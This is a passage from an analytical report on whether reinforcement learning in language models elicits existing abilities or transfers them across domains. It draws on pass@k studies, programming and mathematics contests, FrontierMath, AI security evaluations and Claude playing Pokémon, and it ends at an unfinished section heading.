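Consider a hypothetical test with two problems. The base model solves the first in 20 per cent of attempts and the second in 2 per cent. After training, it solves the first in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the second. Averaging over both problems gives:

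| Attempts allowed | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 10 | 54% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model is far better than the base model when each gets one attempt, which is what most users want. But with 100 attempts the base model nearly always finds both solutions, so training narrowed the range of problems the model could solve.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families with versions trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The trained versions scored higher with one attempt per problem, by nearly 30 points in one case. As the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. With 128 attempts at each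 Minerva problem, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version. Tests with programming problems and questions about images gave similar results.

Lucky guesses could produce the same curves, so Yue and colleagues read each model's solutions to the GSM8K problems it had solved in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had sound solutions for five of the six problems they could judge. Guessing is less likely to work in programming because an answer has to pass several tests.

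Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning mostly makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already reach, while imitating a stronger model can add new ones. Their results fit the view that training elicits existing abilities, but the gain in pass@1 may not come from better reasoning. A base model that solves a problem every time but formats the answer correctly in only one attempt out of twenty would have low pass@1 and high pass@100. Yue and colleagues gave the base models no worked examples in the prompt and note that their output was often badly formatted, so some of the trained models' lead with few attempts probably came from better formatting.

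Wu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment suggests that the limit isn't absolute. After training with correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did better on average than the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. Wu and colleagues think the model learned to chain single calculations that it could already do reliably. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct didn't beat its own untrained best of 16, even with correct rewards. The untrained Qwen might also have caught up with the hundreds of attempts that Yue and colleagues allowed.

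Two other experiments with small models give mixed evidence of elicitation. After Zouak and colleagues' imitation stage, reinforcement learning raised the success rate on counterexamples from 35 to 50 per cent with one attempt, but only from 64 to 68 per cent with eight. This looks like elicitation. Yin and colleagues' mathematics copy kept its lead on AIME even with 32 attempts, though the lead might have disappeared with more.

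If mathematics training only elicits legal ability, the base model's score over many attempts shows roughly where the gains in law will stop.

### Models that start too weak to benefit

Training can only elicit an ability that the base model already has to some degree. With GRPO, if every attempt at a problem is wrong, none scores above the average and the model has nothing to learn from. An experiment on causal reasoning shows how much this can matter. Researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters to calculate probabilities in diagrams of cause and effect. Some questions asked how often two things occur together, others asked what would happen if someone intervened, and the hardest asked what would have happened if the past had been different.

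Reinforcement learning generalized better than imitation to other question types and to larger diagrams, but only for some combinations of model size and training questions. The models needed to be competent enough at the start. Models that met this condition improved at choosing how to sum over the unknown quantities and made fewer errors in the intermediate calculations, with the largest improvements on complex questions. Part of the gain goes beyond learning a format, because the calculations themselves improved.

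A weak base model can therefore make transfer look impossible when a stronger one would have shown it. This may have happened with law in the study by Hu and colleagues, which used a small model.

### Benchmarks that hide the difference

Researchers normally guard against memorisation by training on one part of a benchmark and testing on the other. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how much this separation matters by also training models on the test questions. With reinforcement learning, the models scored almost the same either way. On MATH, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 74.8 per cent after learning from the training questions and 74.4 after learning from the test questions. On the HeadQA healthcare exams, the scores were 75.1 and 75.6.

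Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that such benchmarks can't measure generalisation, since held-out questions are no harder for the models than ones they have practised. It could also be read as good news, because the models evidently weren't memorising answers. On HeadQA, training on a tenth of the training questions raised the model's score from 52.2 to 72.2, seven eighths of the gain from training on all of them. The model probably learned how to use or present what it already knew, since so few questions could hardly have taught it that much medicine.

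Chen and colleagues then looked for weaknesses that don't show up in the average score. They trained five copies of each model, each on MATH problems of a single difficulty level. The copies had nearly identical overall averages, but copies trained on hard problems did well on easy ones, while copies trained on easy problems did badly on hard ones.

In another test, Chen and colleagues grouped about 45,000 mathematics problems by similarity of meaning and trained a model on 2,000 that were very alike. It gained 17.5 points on the most similar of the remaining problems, 0.75 on the next group and nothing on the third. On the two most distant groups it lost 1.25 and 2.5 points. The researchers conclude that narrow training can do harm, but each group had only 80 problems, so a loss of 2.5 points is two problems and could easily be chance. It is much clearer that the gain didn't carry over to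 most of the problems, even though all of them were mathematics. Whether mathematics training transfers to law may depend on how varied the mathematics was.

### Controls for a claim of transfer

Suppose a developer reports that mathematics training raised a model's score on legal questions by 10 points. The most informative check is to train a second copy on the same problems but reward it for any answer in a readable form. If its legal score rises by 8 points, only the other 2 can be attributed to the mathematics. On MATH500, the format reward alone accounted for 13.8 points of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 29.1-point gain. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* also recommends using random or wrong rewards as controls. These controls can subtract too much, because random rewards may bring out a real skill, but they show how much of the gain depended on marking the mathematics correctly. Putting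 a few worked examples in the prompt is a substitute that takes less compute.

Repeating the experiment with a different family of models reduces the risk of mistaking one family's habits, such as Qwen's use of code, for transfer. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, Llama's much smaller gains in conversation changed the conclusion considerably. The second family has to be capable enough to learn from the training, or its failure to improve would be weak evidence about transfer.

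The legal questions should be new too, for example based on judgments published after the models' pretraining data ended. Fresh questions are easier to generate for arithmetic than for law, but automatically generated ones, such as Wu and colleagues' expressions, may test a much narrower skill than the benchmark they replace.

The developer should also report the legal scores of both the base and the trained model at several numbers of attempts per question, perhaps 1, 16 and 256, counting a question as solved if any attempt is correct. If the gain is large with one attempt and gone by 256, the training made existing legal ability more reliable. The questions should require written answers, so that guessing doesn't inflate the scores when the models get many attempts.

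Outsiders can test a finished commercial model on new questions, but without its base model they can't run the format-only control or compare the two models' scores at several values of k.

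## Specialised against general systems in programming and mathematics contests

A developer can compare its own commercial models, which outsiders can't retrain. In 2024, OpenAI entered a system tuned for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school pupils. It later gave the same problems to a model without that tuning, which scored much higher. OpenAI described both systems in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). They are long obsolete, but the report compares deliberate specialisation with broader training on the same problems and gives figures for most of the steps.

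### Building a system for one contest

OpenAI built its contest system, o1-ioi, from o1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It continued this training with an emphasis on hard programming problems, C++ and the olympiad's submission format. Contestants may submit at most 50 programs per problem, so the engineers also designed a procedure for choosing which of the system's programs to submit.

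The olympiad splits each problem into subtasks, which earn points separately. For each subtask, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 candidate programs. It also wrote programs to generate 256 random test inputs and to check that they met the problem's constraints. Candidates that produced identical outputs on every input went into one cluster, since they probably computed the same thing. The procedure ranked the clusters using a learned scoring function and penalties for errors and failed tests. Engineers had tuned the weights on earlier olympiads. The procedure then went through the subtasks, starting with the hardest, and submitted the top program from each subtask's top cluster.

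OpenAI trained its next model, o3, with more reinforcement learning and used no such procedure with it. o3 received each problem whole and wrote 1,024 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. The table gives the scores out of 600. A gold medal required about 360 points.

| System | Submissions per problem | How OpenAI chose them | Score |
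|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | at random | 156 |
| o1-ioi | 50 | hand-built procedure | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | no selection | 362.14 |
| o3 | 50 | most computation | 395.64 |

In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213, which put it in the 49th percentile. The result with 10,000 submissions shows that it could write enough correct programs for a gold medal, much as base models can solve many mathematics problems when they get enough attempts. But it mostly failed to pick out the correct programs. Its hand-built selection procedure gained 57 of a possible 206 points over random selection.

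o3 did some of this checking itself. When a solution was hard to verify, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, then compared the outputs of the two. The engineers had built a related check into o1-ioi's procedure by hand, and OpenAI reports that o3 came to it through reinforcement learning alone.

OpenAI also simulated contests on Codeforces, a competition website that rates programmers by their results.

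| System | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, not trained to reason at length | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, full procedure | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

The full o1-ioi system scored 541 points higher than o1. Extra training on programming accounts for 134 of those points, and selecting among programs that the model wrote accounts for the other 407. o3 did not use the hand-built selection and scored 510 points higher than the full o1-ioi system.

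### How much programming was in o3's training

These results show that further reinforcement learning had made the contest engineering unnecessary, but not that o3's skill carried over from other domains, because programming was a trained domain. OpenAI had already trained o1 to write and run code, and o3 could hardly have learned to test its programs during reinforcement learning unless that training included programming tasks.

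The report doesn't disclose how many contest problems either model was trained on. o3, the "general" system, may have trained on more of them than o1-ioi, the specialised one. A controlled comparison would give two copies of o1 equal amounts of further training, one on contest problems alone and the other on a broad mixture. OpenAI changed both the amount of training and the selection method, and perhaps the mixture too. o3 might have scored even higher with o1-ioi's selection method, but OpenAI published no score for that combination.

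o3 took the olympiad after the event, in a later version than the one tested on Codeforces and with newer training data. OpenAI says that the contest took place after this version's training cutoff and that a search found none of its problems in the training set. That makes contamination unlikely, but it doesn't rule out years of similar olympiad problems.

OpenAI also tested the models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from software projects. o1-preview beat GPT-4o by 8.1 percentage points, o1 beat o1-preview by 8.6, and o3 beat o1 by 22.8. OpenAI takes this as evidence that better reasoning helps outside contests. Fixing a bug in a large project is unlike solving an olympiad problem, so the gains could be transfer. But OpenAI doesn't rule out that o3 was also trained on software repair, in which case its contest and SWE-bench scores could have risen for separate reasons.

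Contest-specific engineering remained useful for other models. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) reports a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The method generates many programs, clusters them by behaviour, ranks the clusters and submits programs from each in turn. It is similar to the method OpenAI had built for o1-ioi and then dropped.

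### A general method for olympiad proofs

The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that OpenAI claimed in 2025 that an unreleased model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Its score of 35 points out of 42 was enough for a gold medal. OpenAI ran the test itself, in two 4.5-hour sessions without internet or tools. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and three former olympiad winners graded them.

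OpenAI said it had not trained the model specifically on olympiad tasks, and its researcher Alexander Wei described it as a general-purpose reasoning model. His colleague Jerry Tworek said the same reinforcement-learning system had helped train ChatGPT Agent and a model that came second in a programming contest lasting almost ten hours.

The result surprised people because a program can't easily grade a proof written in prose. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had said of the proofs a model would write during training that "you can't hire enough humans to grade those". The Decoder also notes that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked how the model's architecture differed, what each problem cost, what data OpenAI had used and whether the ability would transfer to other sciences, none of which OpenAI had disclosed.

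Wei describes a general method, but a general method can still be used with specialised data. If OpenAI had applied it to thousands of olympiad-style proofs, the high score would reflect the training data's coverage of such problems, even though nothing had been built specifically for the olympiad. If training had contained no proofs, the same score would be striking evidence of transfer. OpenAI's statements are consistent with both possibilities.

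Another OpenAI researcher, Noam Brown, presented the proofs as progress on a hard-to-verify task, since they run to pages and take experts hours to grade. Commenters on an online forum disagreed about whether "hard to verify" was a fair description. One defended it because proofs are harder to check than numerical answers and programs, which a computer can mark at once. OpenAI's earlier models had been much better at numerical problems than at proofs, so doing well on proofs was a real change. The same commenter had no strong view on whether the method would work for other tasks that take experts hours to judge.

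The opposing commenter cared about a different kind of difficulty, such as acting well in messy real-world conditions. Anyone can in principle translate a proof into a formal language and have a computer check it, so training might have given the model something like an internal proof checker, which would not help with tasks that have no formal rules. The commenter also doubted that OpenAI had left proofs out of the reinforcement learning, and pointed out that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind built for mathematics, had done well on olympiad problems without being general.

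The disagreement is partly about words. Checking a proof takes a lot of work, but experts who do it nearly always agree, which isn't true of an essay or a business plan. Proofs therefore fall between contest programming and the open-ended work for which developers use reward models. The olympiad result is good evidence that OpenAI could train a model even though proofs are hard to check, but it is little evidence about tasks on which experts disagree.

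Research-level proofs are even harder to check. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on ten problems from First Proof, a challenge set by specialists in several fields. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness in this challenge is "hard to establish without expert review".

### FrontierMath Tier 4

The research organisation Epoch AI avoided the problem of marking proofs by asking only for answers. Its FrontierMath benchmark consists of unpublished problems by professional mathematicians. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model may run Python code while it works, and it submits a short program that returns the answer. The marking program doesn't assess the reasoning.

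Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath. For each problem, a professor or postdoctoral researcher condensed a few weeks of research into a question with one checkable answer. According to Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), the best score was about 5 per cent when the tier appeared in July 2025. All models together had solved three of its 50 problems, partly by making correct but unjustified assumptions. Epoch AI wrote at the time that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

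In September 2026, OpenAI reported 97.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, its new general model. Sina reports that Astra also solved the one problem no AI had solved before, and that Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated. In June 2026, Epoch AI had corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. Even if right answers to all 19 had been marked wrong, a perfect solver would have scored 62 per cent on the old version, so the errors can't explain a best score of 5 per cent.

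The corrected set has two public problems and 41 private ones, so each private problem is worth 2.4 points. A score of 97.6 per cent matches 40 correct answers on the private problems. Sina reports 90.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which matches 37 correct answers, while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 87.8 per cent for the same model, which matches 36.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has seen part of it. Before the correction, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. A model that had memorised solutions should do better on the problems its developer holds, but GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of those and 55 per cent of the withheld ones. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems, five of them withheld, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. If Astra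 really missed only one problem, it must also have solved nearly all of the withheld ones.

Leaked solutions are therefore a poor explanation, but training on similar mathematics remains a good one. OpenAI says Astra came from work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. In its announcement, it mentions "targeted training for professional environments" but says almost nothing about training in mathematics. The 97.6 per cent could have come from either a huge or a modest programme of mathematical training.

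Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier AI systems had found numerical shortcuts to it, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own. A marking program that checks only the answer would have accepted a shortcut, so his comment is some evidence that the benchmark measured mathematical ability in this case.

Scores were much lower on open problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, five models each attempted 68 unsolved questions from a collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model had to settle each question with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, on a budget of 300 dollars per question. Astra settled two questions (3 per cent), and the other four models settled none. Bloom had picked the questions partly for their difficulty, and writing proofs in Lean made the task harder, so part of the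 drop from 97.6 per cent may have little to do with originality.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question in theoretical computer science. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) links the model to the one behind OpenAI's September claim to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion.

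Adamczewski and Bloom had warned in general terms that, in announcements like this, developers publish successes without failures, often leave out the cost, and rarely show how much people helped. They also warned that it can be unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature. OpenAI's release addresses some of these complaints. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems and that an average result took as much computation as three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro. But OpenAI did not publish the prompts or name the model. Dividing the 372 families by 4,000 problems gives a success rate of about 9 per cent, but this is a loose estimate because a family can cover more than one problem and OpenAI left out results it considered minor.

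The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that most of the results came from one fixed procedure. The exceptions include two of the best-known claims, one about the Riemann zeta function and one about a case of the Hodge conjecture. Human guidance could have mattered more for those two.

Verification had barely begun in the first days. On 7 October, The Free Press Journal described the claims as OpenAI's own and not independently verified. The group of mathematicians OpenAI had consulted about the release had not endorsed them. That day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. About 42 per cent of the main results had a version in Lean. A proof that passes Lean's check follows logically from its assumptions,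 but mathematicians still have to judge whether the formal statement matches the original question and whether the result is new.

Little is known about how OpenAI trained the model. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* repeats OpenAI's statement that an internal model had resolved more than 100 open problems "in less than a month of training". That could mean training on mathematics or the first month of training a general model. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Claims Solution To “Millennium Prize Math Problem” In Just 88 Hours* (2026), which relays a New York Times report on the Navier–Stokes proof, is more specific, describing systems that rely on reinforcement learning to write formal proofs in Lean.

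If that description is accurate, mathematics was a trained domain, and Lean supplied the automatic check that the sceptical forum commenter had predicted. But the description is one sentence in a second-hand news report, and it concerns a model from a year after the olympiad. The manuscripts also range from number theory to mathematical physics. Even a complete check of the proofs wouldn't show whether the model learned methods in some branches and applied them in others, which would be transfer within mathematics, or whether OpenAI trained it on all of them.

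### Contest practice and later careers

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, argued in November 2025 that success in contests predicts little about other work. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, titled *Ilya Sutskever*, he compared two students. One practises contest programming for 10,000 hours, works through every problem and becomes one of the best. The other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agreed that the second student would have the better career.

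Sutskever thinks AI models are like a student drilled for contests, but drilled even more heavily, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate variations. He used this comparison to explain why models do well on hard tests yet can alternate between two bugs, reintroducing each when asked to fix the other. In his account, teams design reinforcement-learning tasks with benchmarks in mind, and what models learn from those tasks doesn't generalise well.

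Patel asked what the second student had been doing before the 100 hours. Sutskever answered that such people have an "it" factor, and that he had known one as an undergraduate. Patel then suggested that pretraining might be a model's 10,000 hours, since it contains so much practice material. On that view, even a model that needs little contest training differs from the gifted student, because it was trained on that material during pretraining. Sutskever replied that he didn't think pretraining had a human equivalent.

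The comparison is persuasive mainly because it states the hours of practice. If two students get the same result, the one who practised less probably has more general talent, and an employer who knows the hours can allow for that. OpenAI didn't publish how much practice o3 had, so the model's Codeforces rating can't be adjusted in the same way. One remedy would be to give every model the same practice before comparing scores, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose.

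The story also doesn't show that drilling is useless, since the drilled student might have had a worse career without the 10,000 hours. Finding out would require comparing the same student before and after practice, as the training experiments do with models. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, training on programming raised the score on a mathematics exam almost as much as training on mathematics did. That is a strong objection to the idea that drilling helps only with the subject drilled, but mathematics is closely related to programming. Sutskever and Patel were talking about judgement and taste, for which the evidence of transfer is much weaker.

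GPT-6 Astra's results partly fit Sutskever's view. OpenAI reports that it scored 14.6 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on FrontierMath Tier 4. But Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found the two models level on a broad index of tests, five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but 164 on the software index, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

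However, OpenAI's own table shows Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 on some programming tests, including DeepSWE (74.1 per cent to 67.4). Astra also scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks, more than double its predecessor's 18.1. OpenAI had trained Astra specifically for professional work, so that gain can't be attributed to mathematics.

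## Hacking and Pokémon: abilities developers say they did not train

OpenAI disclosed its targeted training of Astra, but Anthropic has said it did not train its Claude models for two of their abilities, computer hacking and playing Pokémon. If that is right, both abilities are examples of transfer in large commercial models.

### The security skills of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it released only to selected partners, largely because of the model's computer security abilities. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write for Anthropic: "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They credit general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and argue that the same improvements help a model both repair vulnerabilities,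 which are program flaws an attacker could use, and write exploits, which are working attacks that use those flaws.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tried Mythos Preview on a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. The network had no active defenders and the test didn't penalize the model for setting off alarms, so a well-protected company could be much harder to attack.

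Anthropic also tested both models. Its *System Card* for Mythos Preview (2026) covers CyberGym, in which a model reproduces known vulnerabilities from descriptions, and a test in which a model writes exploits for Firefox. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) adds ExploitGym, an academic benchmark that gives a model two hours to turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit.

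| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's network, average steps out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
| AISI's network, attempts finished | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| CyberGym, vulnerabilities reproduced | 67% | 83% |
| Firefox, working exploits | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| ExploitGym, working exploits out of 898 | 15 | 157 |

The Firefox test had 250 trials, so 181 successes would be 72 per cent. But almost every successful run relied on the same two vulnerabilities, so the figure overstates how many different exploits Mythos Preview could write. When Anthropic removed those two vulnerabilities, it still did better than the earlier models.

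Outside evidence also points to a large gain in writing exploits. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen security benchmarks into one index, on which Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI is less sure of a large gain in finding vulnerabilities. Organisations with access to the model reported a much larger number of serious vulnerabilities that spring, but Anthropic had also paid for a lot of searching. In the heavily audited code library curl, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The skill that needs explaining is therefore mainly writing exploits.

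### How far security is from programming

People who look for vulnerabilities read code, guess where it might fail and run it to find out. Programmers do much the same when they debug, and repairing a vulnerability is ordinary programming. Going from programming to security is therefore near transfer, which would be much less surprising than going from mathematics to law.

The size of the jump isn't strong evidence of special training either. An exploit usually needs several steps to work in sequence. If there are n steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, then

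chance of a working exploit = p^n

If an exploit takes ten steps, a model that gets each step right 70 per cent of the time succeeds in about 3 per cent of attempts. At 90 per cent per step, it succeeds in about 35 per cent. These numbers are hypothetical, and real models can retry a failed step, but a moderate general improvement could multiply the number of exploits by ten or more in this way. The CyberGym gain was only 16 points, perhaps because reproducing a vulnerability takes fewer steps than exploiting it.

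Mythos Preview improved broadly, as Anthropic's explanation requires. The company combines many benchmarks into an internal index, which began to rise 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before around the time of this model, depending on where one places the break in the trend.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compares progress in security with progress in software engineering, which AISI considers a related but broader skill. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of security tasks that models could complete 80 per cent of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months. It calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks, using data from METR, a non-profit research organisation. The rates could be similar because one general ability drives both, or because developers trained hard on both.

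Mythos Preview was then well above the security trend, but adding it to the software data only shortened the doubling time from 4.2 months to 4. Something beyond programming skill may have improved its security work. I put little weight on this because one model can't move a fitted trend very far. Mythos Preview also solved all six of AISI's longest security tasks every time, so the test was too easy to measure its horizon precisely.

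### What "not explicitly trained" leaves open

Anthropic's denial, written by Carlini and colleagues, could still be true if Mythos Preview had repaired thousands of security flaws during its programming training, as long as nobody was trying to teach it to attack systems. Some readers have taken the denial more broadly. According to the newsletter article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks, which Carlini and colleagues did not claim.

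A developer could include such tasks unintentionally. CyberGym's 1,507 tasks come from vulnerabilities in real open-source projects, and anyone who builds programming exercises from such projects' past bug fixes will also include security fixes unless they filter them out.

Anthropic had also deliberately trained an earlier model for security. Its *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) describes Claude's previous security skills as byproducts of developing a generally useful assistant, but says a small team worked specifically on making Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at finding and patching vulnerabilities. The team avoided work that clearly favoured attackers, such as advanced exploitation.

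If Anthropic reused that team's training material for Mythos Preview, the model may have applied what it learned from finding and patching vulnerabilities to exploiting them. That transfer would matter for safety, because the largest gain came in the skill that Anthropic had deliberately avoided training. But it would be transfer within security, and would reveal little about whether training on ordinary programming teaches a model to hack.

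Training could plausibly have covered security work, because much of it is easy to check. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on errors in how programs handle memory, partly because a standard tool can confirm that such an error is real. All 112 reports that Opus 4.6 produced for Firefox were genuine. Tasks that can be checked this reliably suit reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so a developer has a good reason to include them.

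Finding new vulnerabilities does rule out contamination, because a model can't have memorised a report that didn't exist. Carlini and colleagues turned to unknown vulnerabilities for this reason. Mythos Preview found one in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. But practice on similar old vulnerabilities could still have helped, as with contest problems.

Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found more than 500 serious vulnerabilities after Anthropic gave it analysis tools but no specialised knowledge. But Anthropic was describing what the model received during the test, and the model may still have learned a good deal about security in training.

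Anthropic describes Mythos Preview's training data only in general terms, as a mixture of public information, other public and private datasets, and text generated by models. The company does not say there, or in the chapter on security, whether any training tasks involved security.

Anthropic's later releases make the question harder to study. In June, Anthropic (2026) introduced Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of one model, with extra safeguards in Fable 5 that block high-risk security work. It kept this arrangement in September for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, according to their *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). Because the safeguards limit what the public version will do, regardless of what it learned in training, outsiders who test it measure the safeguards along with the skill.

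### Models that developers did specialise

Sonnet 4.5's results give some idea of what deliberate security training can add. On Cybench, a set of security exercises, it solved 76.5 per cent of the challenges when allowed ten attempts at each. Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, had solved 35.9 per cent. Sonnet 4.5 also did better with one attempt than the more expensive Opus 4.1 did with ten. But Sonnet 4.5 had presumably improved in other ways too, and Anthropic did not publish results for a copy without the security training, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from that training.

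OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber may be another useful comparison, but it would test specialisation only if it had extra security training. An AISI chart in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* shows that both GPT-5.5-Cyber and Mythos Preview reached the end of the 32-step network in their best attempts. A model sold for security may have had extra security training, or it may simply refuse fewer requests.

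The ordinary GPT-5.5 finished the network in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested. A newer version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested later finished it in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between 3 and 6 could be chance, but the newer version also finished a second simulated network that no model had completed before. Two general models from different companies reached a similar level within weeks. That could reflect similar general progress, or both companies could have trained on security tasks.

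Tools also matter in security. Anthropic summarises earlier work in which models without security fine-tuning carried out multistage attacks on networks of dozens of computers once researchers gave them a special toolkit. A high score from a model with such a toolkit partly reflects the skill of the people who built the toolkit.

### Claude's progress in Pokémon

In early 2025, Anthropic began streaming Claude playing *Pokémon Red* on Twitch. The player explores a map, trains creatures to fight and earns badges by beating eight gym leaders. According to the stream's page, "Claude has never been trained to play any Pokemon games".

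Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* reported that after more than a month, Claude had failed to beat the game in several runs. David Hershey, the project's lead developer, still considered the project a success because he wanted to see how Claude handled very long tasks.

Later models got much further, but Anthropic changed the harness as well. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act. The blogger qingze, in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased on the Fable 5*, pieced together the main changes from public sources:

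| Model | Progress | Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | near the third gym of *Red* after about 35,000 actions | screenshots, facts read from the game's memory, a navigation tool |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | finished *Red* | new tools for zooming in and saving screenshots; some earlier aids removed |
| Claude Fable 5 | finished *FireRed*, a remake of *Red* | screenshots only, without maps, navigation or extra game data |

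Opus 4.7 had both new tools and fewer of the old aids, so its success can't be credited to the model alone. Fable 5 is a clearer case because it did more with less help, so a better harness can't explain the improvement. But only Anthropic has reported that run, and it didn't publish the code or the number of steps or attempts.

Opus 4.6 also kept better notes than Sonnet 3.5, an older Claude model. After 14,000 steps, Sonnet 3.5 had written 31 files of notes, two of them nearly identical, and was stuck in the second town. After the same number of steps, Opus 4.6 had three badges and ten files sorted into folders, including one on lessons from its mistakes. Keeping good notes is useful in any long task, so Opus 4.6 could easily have learned it from programming. In the discussion of Leech's review of 2025, one commenter guessed that training on checkable tasks teaches models to write text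 that doesn't confuse them later. Training on programming could plausibly improve Pokémon play in this way, though nobody has tested it.

### Gemini and GPT used different harnesses

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* in 406 hours, and a later model, Gemini 3 Pro, finished a Pokémon game in 173 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5 finished one in 6,470 steps. These results don't show which company's model plays best, because the runs used different harnesses and sometimes different games.

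Even hours and steps are hard to compare between runs. Hours depend on how fast the model responds and whether the game pauses while it generates a response. A step might be one button press, or a request to walk to a distant door while a navigation program computes the route. A model with such a program can finish in fewer steps without being any better at interpreting the map.

qingze examined nine open-source harnesses and found only one that showed the model nothing but screenshots. Some of the others claimed to rely on vision but added the player's coordinates from the game's memory on every turn. In one, the model never saw the screen at all. A harness can therefore supply most of the perception that the game seems to test.

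A fair comparison would test several models with the same harness, then one model with several harnesses. qingze did a little of this informally, running different models with the same tools. Fable 5 usually pressed several buttons in a row, averaging 3.3 per call, while Opus 4.8 had never pressed more than three and a smaller Qwen model pressed only one 60 per cent of the time. An earlier small model had written in its notes that no direction of movement worked, then relied on that note for more than 1,800 turns. qingze then added an instruction to treat notes as guesses, which became part of the harness and benefited Fable 5.

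### What Fable 5 knew before it played

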